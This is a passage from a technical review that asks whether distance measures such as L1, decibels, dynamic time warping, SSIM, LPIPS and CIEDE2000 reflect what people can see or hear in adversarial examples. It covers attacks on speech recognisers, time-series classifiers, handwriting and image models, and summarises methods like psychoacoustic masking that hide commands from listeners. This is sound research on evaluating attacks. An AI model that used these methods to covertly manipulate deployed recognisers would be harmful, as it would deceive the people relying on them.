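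| Perturbation | Length of recording | Summed L1 | Mean L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 1 second | 16 | 0.001 | 1.26 | 0.1 |
| Hiss throughout | 1 second | 16 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Burst | 1 minute | 16 | 0.000017 | 1.26 | 0.1 |
| Hiss throughout | 1 minute | 960 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

The two perturbations of the one-second recording have the same L1 distance, but the burst has a hundred times the energy (the squared L2 distance) of the hiss. In a pause between words, the burst would sound like a sharp click, while the hiss might pass for background noise.

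If a recording lasts one minute instead of one second, the summed L1 of a steady hiss is 60 times larger, although the hiss is no louder. A single click is just as audible in the longer recording, but its mean L1 is 60 times smaller. A limit on mean L1 that allows one such click in a one-second recording therefore allows 60 in a one-minute recording, even if they all fall within the same second.

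A change that listeners can't hear can also have a large L1 distance. Adding 0.1 to every measurement in the one-second recording gives an L1 distance of 1,600, a hundred times that of the click. People hear nothing below about 20 vibrations per second, and a constant offset doesn't vibrate at all. At most, a listener would hear a click where the offset begins and ends.

A short delay has a similar effect. Delaying a steady tone of 1,000 vibrations per second that swings between −0.5 and 0.5 by one measurement gives an L1 distance equal to the sum of the differences between neighbouring measurements, as with a picture shifted by one pixel. The tone rises by 1 and falls by 1 in each vibration, so the L1 distance for one second is 2,000, which is 125 times that of the click. A delay of eight measurements turns the tone upside down and gives an L1 distance of about 10,000. Moving the loudspeaker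 17 centimetres further away causes the same delay, half a millisecond.

### Loudness in decibels

Audio researchers usually compare loudness in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the largest value of the perturbation δ with the largest value of the seed x:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

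A perturbation at −20 dB has a peak one-tenth as high as the seed's, and one at −40 dB has a peak one-hundredth as high. If the speech in the example above peaks at 0.5, the click is at −14 dB and the hiss at −54 dB, so this measure distinguishes two perturbations that have the same L1 distance. But it is a relative L-infinity distance, so it does not depend on duration. Noise that stayed at 0.1 for the whole second would also be at −14 dB.

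Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system. They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong phrases for each, and their attack produced the chosen phrase every time. Relative to the seed's peak, the perturbation's peak averaged −31 dB, or about 2.8%, and 95% of the perturbations lay between −45 and −15 dB, or 0.6% and 18%. They likened −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They conceded that the measure may be imperfect but argued that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible. That must be true below some level, but they didn't test listeners to find it.

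Qin, Carlini and colleagues revised this view in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). They say that perturbations in earlier speech attacks were often small in magnitude but obvious to listeners. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes a change of up to 500 levels as fairly perceptible. That is only 1.5% of the largest value a 16-bit file can store, and not far above the limit of 400 in some earlier attacks.

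### Masking

A loud sound can hide a quieter one that is close to it in pitch or time. This effect is called masking, and it also occurs in vision, where texture hides noise. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that people wouldn't hear.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to find where an attacker can add sound. In their example, while a 1,000 Hz tone plays, other tones near that pitch must be louder to be heard than they would in silence.

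Qin and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 measurements and calculate the power at each frequency.
2. Find the peaks that are strong enough to mask nearby frequencies.
3. Combine the thresholds around these peaks with the threshold of hearing in silence. This gives a limit $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency k.
4. Penalize the perturbation wherever its power $p_\delta(k)$, in decibels, exceeds the limit.

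With N = 2,048, the penalty for each window is

$$\frac{1}{N/2+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N/2}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}.$$

The penalty is zero if the perturbation stays below the limit at every frequency, regardless of its L1 distance. The attack starts with an L-infinity cap, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the limits. Once it has a small perturbation that works, it removes the cap and reduces the penalty. This second stage can therefore increase the L1 distance while making the perturbation harder to hear.

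Listening tests confirm that masking helps, though less than "imperceptible" implies. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people judged whether clips were clean. Most were under 31, an age group with good hearing, and 64% used headphones.

| Clips | Called clean |
|---|---|
| Originals | 82% |
| Baseline attack | 14% |
| Attack with masking | 36% |
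| Attack designed for robustness | 2% |
| Robustness and masking combined | 6% |

Masking more than doubled the share of altered clips that passed as clean, but that share was still less than half that of the originals. Even so, listeners could transcribe the altered clips correctly and rarely heard any of the words the attacker wanted the machine to recognize.

### Hearing words and hearing noise

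Many listener studies test whether people still understand the speech or can make out the hidden command, but neither test can show that the perturbation is inaudible.

In the *SirenAttack* (2019) study, Mechanical Turk participants heard 20 original and 20 altered recordings of spoken commands. They recognized 93.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the altered ones, and never heard the attacker's command. But 38.5% found the altered recordings a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. The paper's conclusion that the attack is stealthy is fair for the hidden command but doubtful for the noise.

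*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested six samples on 25 people each. Participants heard a sample three times. After the first time they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal, after the second whether they had heard words, and after the third which of eight phrases it contained. For five of the samples, one or two people picked the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The paper concludes that its samples "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable, but people can notice noise without hearing words in it.

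Schönherr and colleagues also had people transcribe their samples, and nobody understood the hidden text. They then ran a MUSHRA test, in which listeners score the quality of several versions of a recording, including an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version. Masking greatly improved the scores, but Vadillo and Santana (2020) point out in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* that the altered recordings still scored well below the originals. They add that MUSHRA suits moderate losses of quality, and that other tests exist for the small losses an imperceptible attack should cause.

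*Dompteur* (2021) used the same kind of listening test for the opposite purpose, to check whether its defence forces attackers, as intended, to change parts of the sound that people can hear. The results indicated that it does.

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that online studies can't establish imperceptibility, because researchers don't control participants' hearing or headphones. It recommends testing such claims in a soundproof chamber and uses its own online study only to check whether the recordings are plausible. An online study can still show that people hear a perturbation, since poor headphones would usually make it harder to hear.

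### The same noise in quiet and loud recordings

Vadillo and Santana's experiment shows how much the seed input matters. They studied universal perturbations, each a single sound that fools a classifier when added to almost any recording of a given word. They had first tried perturbations made for individual recordings, but considered those undoubtedly imperceptible.

The seeds were one-second recordings of commands such as "yes" and "stop". The perturbations were very quiet by the usual peak measure, averaging below −40 dB for every class except silence. Earlier papers had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable.

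Vadillo and Santana then used a measure based on averages instead of peaks:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i|\delta_i|}{\tfrac1d\sum_i|x_i|},$$

where d is the number of measurements. This is the L1 distance relative to the L1 norm of the seed, in decibels. They calculated it separately for the spoken word, which they defined as the stretch with 95% of the recording's energy, and for the background before and after it. In the background, most perturbations were above −32 dB and about half were above −20 dB. A demonstration page for the study, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a clip at −32 dB by the usual measure and −7 dB by the proposed one.

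In the listening experiment, 18 people each heard 12 clips, named the command in each and rated how natural the clip sounded. They named 94% of the commands correctly, with 4 mistakes on the altered clips and 9 on the originals. But they gave one of the two highest naturalness ratings to 65.5% of the originals, compared with 33% of the altered clips.

Each participant then did six ABX trials, in which a listener hears an original and an altered clip, then hears one of them again and says which it was. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers divided the seeds by average level, and each participant heard clips from only one group.

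| Average level of the seed, 0–1 scale | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.01 | 97.2% (35 of 36) | 85–99% |
| About 0.01 to 0.1 | 91.7% (33 of 36) | 78–98% |
| Above about 0.1 | 55.6% (20 of 36) | 38–72% |

The perturbations had an L2 limit of 0.1, presumably on the −1-to-1 scale. For a one-second recording, that keeps the L1 distance below 13, less than the click or the hiss above. At these distances, people nearly always heard the difference in quiet recordings and did little better than chance in loud ones. A single L1 budget for a whole dataset therefore can't mark the limit of what people can hear. Dividing by the level of the seed, as the average-based measure does, would at least put the three groups in the right order.

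Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners can't distinguish the altered clips when the seed is loud. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that listeners can distinguish them when the seed is quiet, because only six people heard the loud group and the confidence interval includes a success rate of 70%.

*On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (Vadillo and Santana, 2022) extended the work with 36 participants, according to SoS-VO's research-news summary *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*. In an article from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says different types of audio will probably need different measures.

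### Waveform plots

RNN-Test, the tool that changed "Monday" to a dollar sign, also attacks the speech recognition system DeepSpeech. DeepSpeech transcribed one original recording as "the shop as closed on mondays" and the altered version as "the shop as close tan monas". Guo and colleagues base their claim that the changes to speech are imperceptible on an average L2 distance below 0.04. They didn't test listeners, but they overlay the two waveforms in a plot of 500 measurements, or about three hundredths of a second.

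The paper doesn't give the scale for the figure of 0.04, and how convincing the figure is depends on that scale. If it is an ordinary L2 distance on a −1-to-1 scale, the average change in a four-second recording is at most about 5 levels out of 32,768, which is very faint. If it is a root-mean-square average, the typical change is about 1,300 levels, more than twice the peak that *WaveGuard* calls fairly perceptible.

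The plot doesn't settle whether people can hear the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner published a similar plot for a perturbation at −30 dB and found the waveforms nearly indistinguishable. At that level, the perturbation's peak is only about 3% as high as the speech's, so the thickness of the plotted line hides much of it, but people can hear a sound that quiet during a pause in the speech.

### Spikes on smooth curves

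Sensor readings and medical traces, by contrast, may be viewed as plots. These curves are often smooth, with no texture to hide a change. Suppose a temperature log has 1,000 readings on a 0-to-1 scale. Raising one reading by 0.5 gives an L1 distance of only 0.5 but produces a visible spike on the graph, whereas raising every reading by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 10 and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. On a heart trace, a spike might also look like part of a beat, so it could change the meaning of the trace as well as its appearance.

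One remedy is to measure how much the perturbation changes from one reading to the next:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|.$$

This sum is 1 for a spike of 0.5 in the middle of the log and 0 for the constant rise. If the readings instead alternately go up and down by 0.01, the L1 distance is still 10 but the sum is about 20. The sum is a better guide to jaggedness than L1, but it shouldn't be the only limit, because it would allow a constant rise of any size.

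*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that judged attacks on time series by smoothness and bounded variation as well as by norms. Its own attack uses only an L-infinity limit, of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalized data. The attack trains a network to produce perturbations in a single pass, which is faster than calculating gradients for every new input. In its last step, the single-pass version keeps only the sign of each output and moves every reading up or down by the full limit. For a series of 144 readings, a limit of 0.3 gives an L1 distance of about 43, and the perturbation jumps by 0.6 wherever the sign changes.

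Baronov and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be visible. Ordinary gradient attacks often left jagged marks on the curves, while GENADA's perturbations were sometimes smoother and sometimes easier to see. The team didn't run a study with viewers.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) deals with delays by aligning two series before comparing them. Each reading in one series has to match at least one reading in the other. The first readings match each other, as do the last, and the matches can't go backwards in time. Among all the alignments π that follow these rules, DTW picks the one with the smallest total difference:

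$$\mathrm{DTW}_1(x,x')=\min_\pi \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}|x_i-x'_j|.$$

Delaying the single pulse 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 (the seed) by one step gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0. The L1 distance between the two series is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. The DTW distance is 0 because DTW can match every value with an equal one. It matches the seed's second 0 with both the second and third 0 of the delayed series, then the values 1, 3, 1 in order, and finally the seed's last two zeros with the delayed series' last 0.

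| Altered series | What changed | L1 | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 | The pulse comes one step later | 6 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 2, 0 | A spike follows the pulse | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 1, 0 | The peak lasts twice as long | 3 | 0 |

L1 ranks the delay as the largest change and the spike as the smallest, while DTW ranks the spike as the largest. DTW's weakness, shown in the last row, is that it also ignores stretching. A viewer could see that the peak lasts longer, and the length of a peak may matter in a medical trace. Practical versions of DTW limit how many steps apart two matched readings can be.

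Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, argue for using DTW in anomaly detection, the automated search for unusual patterns in data from machines, networks or patients. In their example, a small shift raises the norm distance between two series from 0.2 to 1.4 but leaves the DTW distance at 0.2. They also cite earlier studies in which attackers worked under a DTW limit. Such a limit allows every perturbation that an equal norm limit allows, because matching the readings one to one is always a permitted alignment. It also allows other perturbations, and defences built for norm limits did little against these.

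Liu and colleagues then derive a guarantee. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a series and takes a percentile of the resulting anomaly scores. From this they calculate an L2 radius r within which the detector's decision can't change, with high probability. They convert it into a DTW radius

$$e=\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M \quad\text{if } r>R,\qquad e=0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

R and M are computed from the gaps between each reading and the highest and lowest readings near it in time. M is the largest gap, and R is the L2 norm of the gaps. A flat series has no gaps, so the guaranteed radius e equals r. With r = 5, R = 3 and M = 1, e is about 3.1. A series that swings sharply may get no guarantee, because R can exceed r.

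Under DTW attacks, the method improved a standard accuracy score by up to 18.7% over a defence with an L2 guarantee. This is good evidence for DTW as a security limit, but not evidence about perception. Companies use anomaly detectors because people can't watch all the data, so nobody is looking at most series and could notice a change.

### Operators at an accelerator

The observers are easier to identify at CERN's particle accelerator, where crystals steer stray particles away from the beam. Operators rotate each crystal to find the angle at which it works, while two monitors record radiation. A network takes this signal as input in overlapping windows and estimates the probability that the crystal is aligned. The operators look for the right angle on the resulting probability curve.

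Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, ask whether a perturbation is plausible as sensor noise, and they base their limits on noise in real signals. One part of the perturbation can be up to 10% of each monitor's standard deviation and has the same shape in both monitors, because both respond to the same beam. Another part, up to 2%, can differ between them. The L1 distance would be the same for a disturbance shared by both monitors and one twice as large in a single monitor, though an operator might take the second for a faulty sensor.

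Fink and colleagues apply an L1 distance to the network's output rather than its input. They call a run of errors smooth if the L1 distance between the class probabilities of consecutive windows stays below a small limit. For example, if the probabilities go from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. L1 is a sensible measure here because the operators see these probabilities. In one demonstration, a perturbation made the network report an inferior crystal position over a run of windows, and the probability curve changed smoothly. The researchers judged the smoothness from the plot and didn't test operators.

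It also matters whether the distance is measured before or after the signal is normalized. To normalize a window, a program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation before the network reads it. Adding a constant to the whole signal can therefore produce any L1 distance without changing what the network receives. An attack applied after normalization can produce inputs that no real signal could. One such attack appeared to leave only 9.5% of the test windows correctly classified and unaffected. When Fink and colleagues checked its results against the real system and their noise limits, the figure was 76.7%.

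### Handwriting

A tablet records handwriting as a series of pen positions. A reader sees the line but not the timing of the points along it. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) exploit this in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*. Their attack repeatedly inserts a point halfway between two neighbours where the series is least salient to the network, and deletes a point where it is most salient. The number of points stays the same.

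Each pair of edits shifts all the points between them by one place in the list. Suppose a character has 50 points, with neighbouring points 0.1 apart when the horizontal and vertical differences are added. Inserting a point after the fifth and deleting the forty-fifth gives an L1 distance of about 4, although the drawn line barely changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, with the limit of 0.1 that Tamura and colleagues used, gives an L1 distance of up to 10 and makes the strokes visibly shaky. Three or four pairs of edits could exceed that distance and still leave a smoother line.

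The edits also fooled networks that the attacker hadn't studied. On handwritten digits, they reduced the accuracy of one such network from 98.2% to 68.8%, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reduced it only to 97.1%. The L2 attack was stronger against the network it was designed for, reducing its accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 25.5% for the edits.

Tamura and colleagues compared the drawn characters using image measures and say that studies with people should follow. Some edits are visible, because deleting a point at a sharp corner cuts the corner off. Whether an edit is noticeable could also depend on the viewer. Someone reading a note sees only the finished line, while a forensic examiner might replay the pen's movement and notice a change in its speed.

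## Comparisons with other measures of visible change

Like Tamura and colleagues, many researchers use image measures when a study with viewers would be slow or expensive. Common alternatives to L1 for photographs are SSIM, LPIPS and CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference.

### SSIM and local structure

SSIM, which failed to match viewers' thresholds in Sen and colleagues' experiment, compares two images one small window at a time:

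1. Place a window, often 11 by 11 pixels, at the same position in both images.
2. Calculate each image's average brightness in the window (μ), its variance (σ²), and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when light and dark areas line up in the two images.
3. Combine these into a score for the window.
4. Repeat across the whole image and average the scores.

The score for a window is

$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

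On a 0-to-1 scale, the constants are usually $C_1$ = 0.0001 and $C_2$ = 0.0009. Identical images score 1.

The table shows the score for two ways of changing every pixel by 0.02, or about 5 levels, on a smooth patch and a textured patch. The smooth patch is a uniform mid-grey, and the textured patch has the same average brightness with a standard deviation of 0.2. The L1 distance is the same in all four cases.

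| Change | Smooth patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Half brighter, half darker, unrelated to the texture | 0.69 | 0.995 |

SSIM roughly reflects masking. Noise lowers the score much more on a clear sky than on gravel, and slightly brightening the whole image hardly lowers it.

SSIM handles shifts no better than L1 does. When black and white stripes one pixel wide move sideways by one pixel, the covariance between the original and shifted images is negative everywhere, and the score drops almost to −1, the lowest possible value.

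### LPIPS and learned similarity

LPIPS uses a network that has already learned to classify photographs:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of activations, one per channel.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract the two images' lists from each other, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, and square the results.
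4. Average over positions and add up the layers.

If $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p}$ is the scaled list at position p of layer l, which has $P_l$ positions, the distance is

$$\sum_l \frac{1}{P_l}\sum_p \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p}(x) - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{p}(x')\right)\right\|_2^2,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists channel by channel. The weights $w_l$ come from experiments in which people chose which of two distorted patches looked more like an original.

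The L1 distance treats every coordinate separately, whereas LPIPS uses a network whose channels respond to edges, textures and larger patterns. LPIPS can therefore give different scores to a scratch and to scattered noise with the same L1 distance. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) cite a finding by the creators of LPIPS that it agrees with human perception better than SSIM does.

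### CIEDE2000 and colour

L1 adds up changes in red, green and blue as if they were interchangeable. CIEDE2000 starts by converting each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equal. If X, Y and Z are weighted sums of the pixel's red, green and blue light, and the subscript n marks their values for white, then

$$L^* = 116\,f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - 16, \quad a^* = 500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right], \quad b^* = 200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right].$$

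The function f is a cube root except for very dark colours. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow.

The next step splits the difference between two colours into lightness (ΔL′), strength of colour (ΔC′) and hue (ΔH′). CIEDE2000 divides each by a factor that reflects how sensitive people are to it in that part of the colour space, then combines them:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

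The last term is a correction that matters mostly for blues.

Raising all three colours of a mid-grey pixel by 10 levels and raising only green by 30 levels both give an L1 distance of 30 levels. The colour difference is about 3.7 in the first case and about 19 in the second, because the pixel turns visibly green.

According to Rony and colleagues, people generally can't see a colour difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. These thresholds are for comparing two colours and don't apply reliably to photographs. For example, the typical viewer in Sen and colleagues' study only just noticed a 9.5-level change across the whole panda picture, which would be a colour difference of about 3.5 on a mid-grey pixel.

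CIEDE2000 is also hard for an attacker to minimize. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses plain CIELAB distance instead, because the corrections in CIEDE2000 make the search harder and no Lp distance in any colour space reproduces them.

### One attack, five distances

Rony and colleagues built an attack that can minimize any of these measures. At each step, it lowers the chosen distance plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. It adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, so the same search works for distances with very different scales.

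The table gives the results after 1,000 steps, when every version fooled the network on every image. The averages are geometric means of the median distances for three networks, one trained ordinarily and two trained against attacks. The last three columns are for the individual ImageNet networks, all ResNet-50s.

| Distance minimized | CIFAR-10 average | ImageNet average | Ordinary training | Trained on L2 attacks | Trained on L-infinity attacks |
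|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.69 | 12.10 | 4.25 | 40.41 | 10.33 |
| L2 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| SSIM (1 = identical) | 0.9998 | 0.99996 | 1 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| LPIPS | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.089 | 0.063 |

Each row describes a different set of adversarial samples, measured only by the distance that the attack minimized. Rony and colleagues don't give the LPIPS of the samples with the smallest L1 distance, or the L1 distance of the samples with the smallest LPIPS, so their results can't show how closely the measures match for a given image.

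The choice of measure affects which network looks harder to attack. Measured by L1, attacking the network trained on L2 attacks requires a change almost four times as large as attacking the one trained on L-infinity attacks, but the change is slightly smaller when measured by CIEDE2000.

The reported CIEDE2000 values are probably not on the scale that the visibility thresholds assume. For the ordinary network, the smallest successful change had an L2 distance of about 0.10. Spread over mid-grey pixels, a change of that size would have a total CIEDE2000 of nearly 6, but the table gives 0.13. The value of 0.13 therefore doesn't show that the change is invisible, even though it is below 1.

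The LPIPS figures are uncertain too. For the ordinary network, the 1,000-step search ended with a larger distance (0.021) than the 100-step search (0.014), so the search wasn't reliably finding the minimum. A version of the paper with more comparisons gives 0.0024 for the same network. The L1 figures are the same in both versions.

### Colour distance against L2

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, report several distances for the same samples, though not L1. They replaced the L2 distance in Carlini and Wagner's attack with CIEDE2000. They also tested I-FGSM, an iterative version of Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack.

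| Attack | L2 | Largest change, levels | CIEDE2000, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.94 | 1.02 | 255.92 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 |
| The same attack with CIEDE2000 | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 |

Minimizing the colour distance reduced it by 39% but increased L2 by 37% and the largest change by 76%. An attacker can therefore make larger changes in red, green and blue where people are less sensitive to colour. The exact numbers are doubtful because Rony and colleagues later found errors in this team's CIEDE2000 code.

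The I-FGSM row shows that a better measure of the change in each pixel doesn't solve the problem of adding pixels up. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, an L2 distance of 1.94 means nearly every coordinate moved by one level, as in the panda image. The root-mean-square colour difference per pixel is about 0.86, which is below the threshold for visibility. Yet the total is nearly five times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, because both teams combine the pixels as L2 does, and faint changes to every pixel add up.

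### Three norms with three budgets

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) reports the LPIPS of attacks under different norms. The table below shows its results for PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained to resist L-infinity attacks and correctly classified 92.9% of unaltered images. The L2 distances are calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios, and the largest possible L1 distances are calculated from the perturbation budgets.

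| Norm | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Mean LPIPS | Approximate L2 | Largest possible L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12 | 41.2% | 0.0080 | 1.7 | 12 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 74.9% | 0.0010 | 0.5 | 28 |
| L-infinity | 0.03 | 72.1% | 0.0076 | 1.5 | 92 |

The L2 attack had a much tighter budget than the other attacks, so its perturbations were only about a third as large as theirs, even when measured by L2. A looser L2 budget would have given a higher LPIPS. The results therefore don't establish that L2 attacks are the hardest to see and L1 attacks the easiest.

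The L1 attack also succeeded more often, fooling the network on more than half of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about a fifth for the L2 attack. Tran and colleagues measured LPIPS only on successful samples, so the averages come from different sets of images. A fair ranking would compare equally effective attacks on the same images, as in Duhme and colleagues' comparison of norms.

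Tran and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and got similar LPIPS scores under L1 (0.0096) and L-infinity (0.0085). They describe the L1 changes on CIFAR-10 as "rather obvious to the naked eye", with odd-coloured pixels scattered over the picture. The higher L1 score agrees with their judgement, but the gap is small for such a clear visible difference. They judged the pictures themselves, without a viewer study.

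### What a low score means

No LPIPS value marks the point where people start to see a change. *T-MLA* (2025), which attacks image-compression networks, calls 0.01 a "widely accepted visibility threshold" and treats lower scores as confirming that its perturbations are invisible. By that standard, Tran and colleagues' obvious L1 changes, which scored 0.0096, would be invisible. Shirian and colleagues' cap on L1 attacks, which cut median LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049, would seem to have made visible changes invisible, but nobody tested that with viewers.

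*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes one of its attacks as "reasonably imperceptible" at an LPIPS of about 0.24, which is 24 times T-MLA's threshold. Perturbations of up to 16 levels in *RAID* have the same average LPIPS, but *RAID* says that they introduce clearly measurable structural changes. It doesn't call any of its perturbations imperceptible, even those of up to 8 levels, which have an average LPIPS of 0.09. *RAID*'s wording is more appropriate because neither paper reports a viewer test that would justify a stronger claim.

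Images with the same LPIPS can also have very different SSIM values. At an LPIPS of 0.24, the average SSIM is about 0.96 in the first paper and 0.63 in RAID. A researcher who could choose which measure to report would have a good chance of finding one that makes the changes seem less visible.

A learned measure also has the same weakness as the classifiers under attack. LPIPS is the output of a neural network, so an attacker can calculate how each coordinate affects the score and change the picture accordingly, as Rony and colleagues' attack does. Their attack and an earlier one designed for LPIPS both succeeded every time against the ordinary ResNet-50, but the earlier attack needed an LPIPS distance of 0.050, while theirs needed 0.0024 in the expanded version of the paper.

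Some of that improvement may reflect changes that are harder to see. But an attack that minimizes LPIPS will also exploit any visible change that LPIPS scores too low. A low score is therefore weaker evidence when the attacker has optimized for it. The same is true of SSIM, CIEDE2000, and the sentence encoders that text attacks use to limit changes.

LPIPS can understate the visible change caused by ordinary image processing. In the 2026 study of image detectors, JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS score than the adversarial perturbations despite "introducing significant artifacts".

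### Scaling against ordinary edits

A score is easier to interpret when compared with that of a familiar edit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026) makes this comparison for an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. The attack moves each coordinate by up to 8 levels to change how confident the model appears without changing its answer.

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
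|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack scores slightly better than the crop on LPIPS and much better on SSIM. The study concludes that the perturbation is about as large as a minor, harmless edit, though larger than the change from high-quality JPEG compression. These comparisons are more informative than 0.067 alone. Including the JPEG figure was candid, because it makes the attack look eleven times worse.

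However, comparing the attack with the crop favors the attack, because cropping and resizing moves edges by a pixel or two, and such small shifts affect most measures much more than they affect what people notice. The attack adds noise, so noise or stronger JPEG compression would be a closer match. Viewers could then say which of two similar-looking changes they noticed first.

Some adversarial images also scored much worse than the averages. The highest LPIPS for a single image was 0.385, more than five times the average for the crop. A reader would need the spread of scores for the ordinary edits as well to know how unusual that is.

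### L1 as a benchmark

L1 has a good defence that doesn't depend on perception. An L1 budget defines exactly which changes are allowed, so two laboratories can test their attacks under the same rules once they agree on the scale, the coordinates and the seeds. With LPIPS they would also have to agree on the network, its weights and how to prepare the images. The errors in the CIEDE2000 code show how easily a complicated measure can be implemented incorrectly.

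L1 comparisons can show how easily a network is fooled, whether or not anyone can see the changes. Rony and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Their attack needed a median L1 distance of only 5.65, compared with 86 for Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack and 111 for another established attack. The network was far easier to fool than the older results suggested.

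L1 is also convenient for proofs. Suppose a linear classifier's score for the correct label leads its rival by m, and raising coordinate i by one unit changes that lead by $w_i$. After a perturbation δ, the lead is at least

$$m - \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\ge\; m - \max_i |w_i| \cdot \|\delta\|_1.$$

The label therefore can't change while the L1 distance is below $m / \max_i |w_i|$. With a lead of 3 and a largest weight of 0.1, no perturbation with an L1 distance below 30 can change the label. Deep networks need more elaborate methods, such as those in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, but the guarantee has the same form.

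This defence supports using L1 to compare attacks and state guarantees, but not the claim that changes within the budget are imperceptible.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues question whether benchmarks based on small perturbations reflect real threats, since many attackers do not need to be imperceptible. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and pirates streaming a boxing match only need to keep it watchable. A defence that covers only small perturbations would not stop either attack.

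In *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, Zhao, Liu and Larson repeat the related point that small, imperceptible perturbations began only as an abstraction. Their attack applies a colour filter to the whole photograph. The filtered image can have a large L1 distance and an obvious difference from the seed, yet still look like an ordinary edit to someone who has never seen the original.

The objection weakens the case for L1 benchmarks as a test of security, though they could still be useful if resistance to small perturbations carried over to other attacks. In Tran and colleagues' results, the CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget, but only 10.7% with an L1 budget. If protection can fail to carry over from one norm to another, there is little reason to expect it to work against a colour filter.

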